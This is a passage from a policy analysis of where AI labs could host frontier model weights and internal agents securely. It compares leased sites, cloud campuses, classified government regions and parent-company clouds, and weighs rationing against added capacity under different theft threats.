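| Arrangement | Who can reach the machines | Who runs the control plane | Public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weight enclaves in separate buildings, with no direct network between them | Vetted staff and escorted visitors | Lab | None |
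| Single-tenant facility that the lab leases and controls | Lab staff, and the landlord's or operator's staff | Lab | Anthropic's new sites, in part |
| Dedicated campus run by a cloud company | The cloud company's staff and contractors | Cloud company | Amazon's New Carlisle campus |
| Isolated government cloud region | The cloud company's staff who hold government clearances | Cloud company, on a separate network | Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions |
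| Cloud owned by the lab's parent company | The parent's staff and contractors | Parent | Google DeepMind |

### A second enclave next door

A lab that follows the SL5 draft needs a separate building for each weight enclave, and the cheapest place for a second building is probably on the same campus. Both buildings would share an operator, fence and guards, and the lab would carry new weights across the site on an encrypted drive.

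One guard post can cover neighboring buildings, but an enclave in another state needs its own because guards must respond to alarms quickly. Thiergart and colleagues adopt an American rule for classified rooms that requires someone to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. A lab can't lock a running rack in a safe, so it should probably plan for 5 minutes.

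No lab has announced an enclave of this kind. The leased facility is much closer to reality.

### Anthropic's leased buildings

In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs computing sites for AI developers (Anthropic, 2025). This was the first major build-out Anthropic took on directly rather than through a cloud company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). By June 2026, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, according to Baltimore Star's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*.

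In August, Anthropic partnered with the investment firm Macquarie Asset Management and with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie (2026) announced that their new company, Theseus Infrastructure, would develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic.

Anthropic described a broader plan, called Anthropic Direct, in its October prospectus. Under this plan, it leases chips directly and puts them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The first facility opened this year.

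| Project | Size | Owner of the buildings | Operator | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack sites in Texas and New York | $50 billion, no power figure | Not stated | Apparently Fluidstack | Efficiency, customer demand and research |
| Theseus | No figures | Theseus, which belongs to GIC and funds that Macquarie manages | Theseus | Capacity |
| Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion of rent over five years | Not stated in general | Partner companies | Less dependence on rival suppliers, and lower costs in the long run |

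The projects probably overlap, since Anthropic names Fluidstack in the prospectus as a provider of data center development and operations.

Anthropic did not give security as a reason in either announcement, and Forlini reports only the two commercial reasons from the prospectus. Anthropic's later negotiations had a similar purpose. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reported early talks to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity as a direct tenant, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers.

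Even when Anthropic leases a site directly, other companies' staff may enter the building. Parekh describes a 330-megawatt campus near Baton Rouge, Louisiana, that should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now develops AI data centers, is building it. Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply Google's TPU chips. So at least two other companies may have people on the site, not counting the firms that repair the chips and the cooling.

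Anthropic Direct therefore only partly fits the definition of a leased facility that the lab controls. Anthropic chooses the chips and gets dedicated space, but other companies run the buildings, and Anthropic has not said who will run the control plane. Anthropic also may not always be the only tenant. *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026) describes the Theseus sites as dedicated to Anthropic, while Macquarie calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant", a term that usually allows for smaller tenants.

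Even so, the new buildings could be good places for in-house models. Hut 8 and Fluidstack do not compete with Claude, so they have less reason than Amazon or Google to want a copy. Leases can also be long enough to pay for serious construction. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a 20-year lease with TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to design radio shielding into a facility from the start, and a tenant can ask for that before construction begins.

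Anthropic tends to commit to a building before it commits to chips. This also helps, because a lab with an empty building can wait a little longer for accelerators that meet the SL5 draft.

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic is using any of these opportunities. Thiergart and colleagues thank Fluidstack's head of security for contributing to their draft, so the company at least knows what the standard would involve. But Fluidstack and the former bitcoin miners have guarded valuable data for far less time than Amazon has, and an ordinary building from them could easily be less secure than New Carlisle.

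Lost revenue may also discourage Anthropic from running in-house models at the Louisiana campus. Parekh cites an estimate that opening the campus one month early could earn Anthropic at least $1.3 billion in extra revenue if all the computing went to customers. Anthropic would give up some of that income for every rack it used to run internal agents.

### A dedicated campus that already exists

For a lab short of space, the great advantage of a cloud company's campus is that it may already be operating. At New Carlisle, for example, Anthropic's software already runs on Amazon's chips.

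Such a campus has a large staff. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* describes a planned campus in West Virginia with three buildings, 1.35 gigawatts and 645 on-site jobs, or about 215 per building. Many of these workers will never enter a machine room, but a lab that wanted to vet everyone with physical access would start with a list of several hundred people it didn't hire. It could shorten the list by taking over one building and giving it a separate entrance and a small repair crew of its own.

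A separate entrance does not secure the control plane. If Amazon manages the campus with the same tools and administrator accounts as its public cloud, the lab still needs confidential computing to keep out remote intruders.

### Isolated government regions

American cloud companies also run regions for classified work. The Pentagon's Impact Level 6 (IL6) applies to cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret. The provider has to keep these services on separate infrastructure, connect them to classified networks instead of the public internet, and staff them with American citizens with security clearances. Regions for Top Secret work have stricter rules. Amazon opened its first in 2014, and Microsoft and Google now sell isolated clouds for this work too. Amazon's GovCloud, which RAND mentions as an option for labs, is a weaker arrangement because customers reach it over the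 internet.

These regions come closer to meeting the SL5 draft than any commercial cloud does. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build their full standard on IL6, which suggests they consider it a sound base but not enough on its own. Government vetting also goes deeper than a private company's can, though it is far from perfect, since Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance when he copied the NSA's files.

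Leading models already run on classified systems. Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI installed a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Venado has about 2,500 Nvidia accelerators, a twentieth of the number in one building at Abilene.

There is no public evidence that an isolated cloud region has enough accelerators for a lab's internal use, though the numbers may be secret. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new AI and supercomputing capacity for the government, with construction to begin in 2026. That is more capacity than New Carlisle has now, but Amazon plans to divide it among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions and has not said how much each will get.

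Even if the classified regions had the chips, a lab could not simply rent them. Amazon and Microsoft reserve these regions for government agencies and their contractors, so the lab would need an agency to sponsor its work. Its researchers would generally need clearances to use the model, and many are not American citizens. Agents would also have to move their code and data through the controls that separate classified networks from other networks. A classified region is therefore a plausible place for a project that a lab runs jointly with the government, but a poor one for everyday research, at least until the rules change.

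### Google DeepMind and its parent's cloud

Google DeepMind does not have to choose between its own site and a partner's, because its parent company designs the TPUs, runs the control plane, holds the keys and owns many of the buildings. Google could turn one of its data centers into a hardened site for in-house models without negotiating with a rival, and its security staff could inspect everything down to the chip design. Meta, which runs its own campus in Ohio, has some of the same freedom.

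This removes the problem of a rival hosting the model, but it does not make the group of people near the weights small. Alphabet, Google's parent, employs more than 180,000 people. Most have nothing to do with DeepMind, but those who maintain the shared data centers and software may greatly affect its security. Because Google's sites are mostly medium-sized, DeepMind could end up running a model in more buildings than a lab that rents one large campus.

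Having all staff work for one employer doesn't prevent spying either. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. Ding had copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over about a year. The files were design documents rather than model weights, but Ding was the kind of insider labs worry about.

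Some of Google's chips are in buildings it does not own. Dina reports that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on data centers it will never own, and that Anthropic leases TPU capacity under that arrangement. Google has not published where it runs DeepMind's in-house models, or whether it keeps them out of buildings that other companies control.

### A site that covers 60% of demand

Suppose a lab wants to run 100,000 agents on its strongest model, and its hardened site has room for 60,000. On the figures from the earlier capacity example, the other 40,000 need 200 replicas, or 14,400 accelerators, which draw about 29 megawatts. That is less than a third of the power of one building at Abilene.

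The lab should first check whether its shortage lasts all day. If it needs 100,000 agents at the busiest hour but 50,000 on average, the site has enough capacity over 24 hours. The lab can then postpone some agents' work until night, and the only drawback is the delay. The options below matter when average demand exceeds the site's capacity.

The delays and numbers of organizations in this table are rough estimates.

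| Option | Delay | Demand met with the strongest model | Added organizations with physical access | Attackers it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ration use | Days | 60% | None | Whatever the hardened site can stop |
| Add a second enclave | Perhaps a year in an existing building, one to four years in a new one | 100% | None next door, two or three at a new site | The same, if it meets the same standard |
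| Send overflow to a dedicated campus | Weeks or months if the lab already rents one | 100% | Two to four | Criminals and some state groups |
| Send overflow to ordinary regions | Days or weeks, if chips are free | 100% | Five to fifteen | Most criminals |

With rationing, a 40% shortfall in capacity reduces the total value of the work by less than 40%, because the lab can drop its least useful tasks first. Suppose the value of each extra agent falls steadily, from a maximum for the first to zero for the 100,000th. The first 60,000 then provide 84% of the total value. If the lab runs the remaining tasks elsewhere on a weaker model that is half as useful, it recovers another 8%, for a total of 92%. If all the tasks are instead equally valuable, the total is 80%. The loss could be larger if the best model's advantage compounds, or if managers misjudge which tasks are most valuable.

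The extra agents also use computing that the lab could sell to customers. At the Louisiana campus's estimated $1.3 billion a month for 245 megawatts of usable computing, 29 megawatts could bring in about $150 million a month. A lab that expects its last 40,000 agents to produce less value than that should ration them, whatever it thinks about security.

A second enclave would meet the whole demand with the same protection, but it would come late. Anthropic says it buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and the shielded rooms and vetted staff also take time. The lab may need the protection sooner. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the November prospectus, in which Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic's policy recommends that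 the industry reach roughly SL4 at about that point. A lab that starts building only then will have to manage with its existing sites for at least a year.

Ordinary cloud regions are the fastest way to add capacity, but renting computing at short notice is expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter. A lab that already pays for idle chips in those regions would avoid the extra cost. Chips on a dedicated campus may be busy serving customers, in which case the lab would have to move that traffic before using them.

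The best choice depends on the attacker. The ranking below weighs the protection against the delay and the lost research.

| Attacker the lab fears most | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Dedicated campus | Ordinary regions | Second enclave | Rationing |
| Rival that also hosts the lab | Dedicated campus run by a company without competing models | Second enclave | Rationing | Ordinary regions |
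| Top-tier state | Rationing | Second enclave | Dedicated campus | Ordinary regions |

Against criminals, a well-run campus with confidential computing is probably good enough, and it gives the lab all its agents within months. Ordinary cloud regions are the second-best option, because criminal groups usually attack over the network and the large cloud companies defend well against such attacks. Giving up a tenth or a fifth of the lab's research to stop a criminal group makes little sense.

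The ranking changes if the threat is a rival that owns the cloud, because its executives could give a team access to the machines. Amazon's campus would then fall to near the bottom, while a similar campus run by Nscale would stay at the top. This threat seems fairly unlikely, so a lab shouldn't choose an independent host just to avoid it if that host costs far more or guards its buildings badly. A rival with no role in hosting the lab has to break in like anyone else, so the ranking for criminals is a better guide in that case.

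To defend against a top-tier state, the lab should ration use of the model now and open a second enclave when it can. Rationing comes first only because it works immediately and gives the state no new target. Once the second enclave is ready, the lab has to decide whether the extra research is worth the risk of a second building that someone could infiltrate.

Rationing protects the lab more when the first site is more secure. Suppose a determined state has a 2% chance of stealing the weights from the hardened site and a 30% chance of stealing them from the campus. If the two risks are independent, using both sites raises the chance of theft from 2% to about 31%. If the hardened site is no more secure than the campus, using both raises it from 30% to 51%. Rationing still helps then, but the lab would gain more by improving its first site.

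A lab could also send overflow to the campus for only part of the year, such as the first weeks after a new model is ready, when staff most want to use it. An opportunistic thief would have about a sixth as much time in two months of exposure as in a full year. This suits a lab that worries mainly about criminals and rivals, because a state that already has a technician on the campus needs only one night with a good opportunity.
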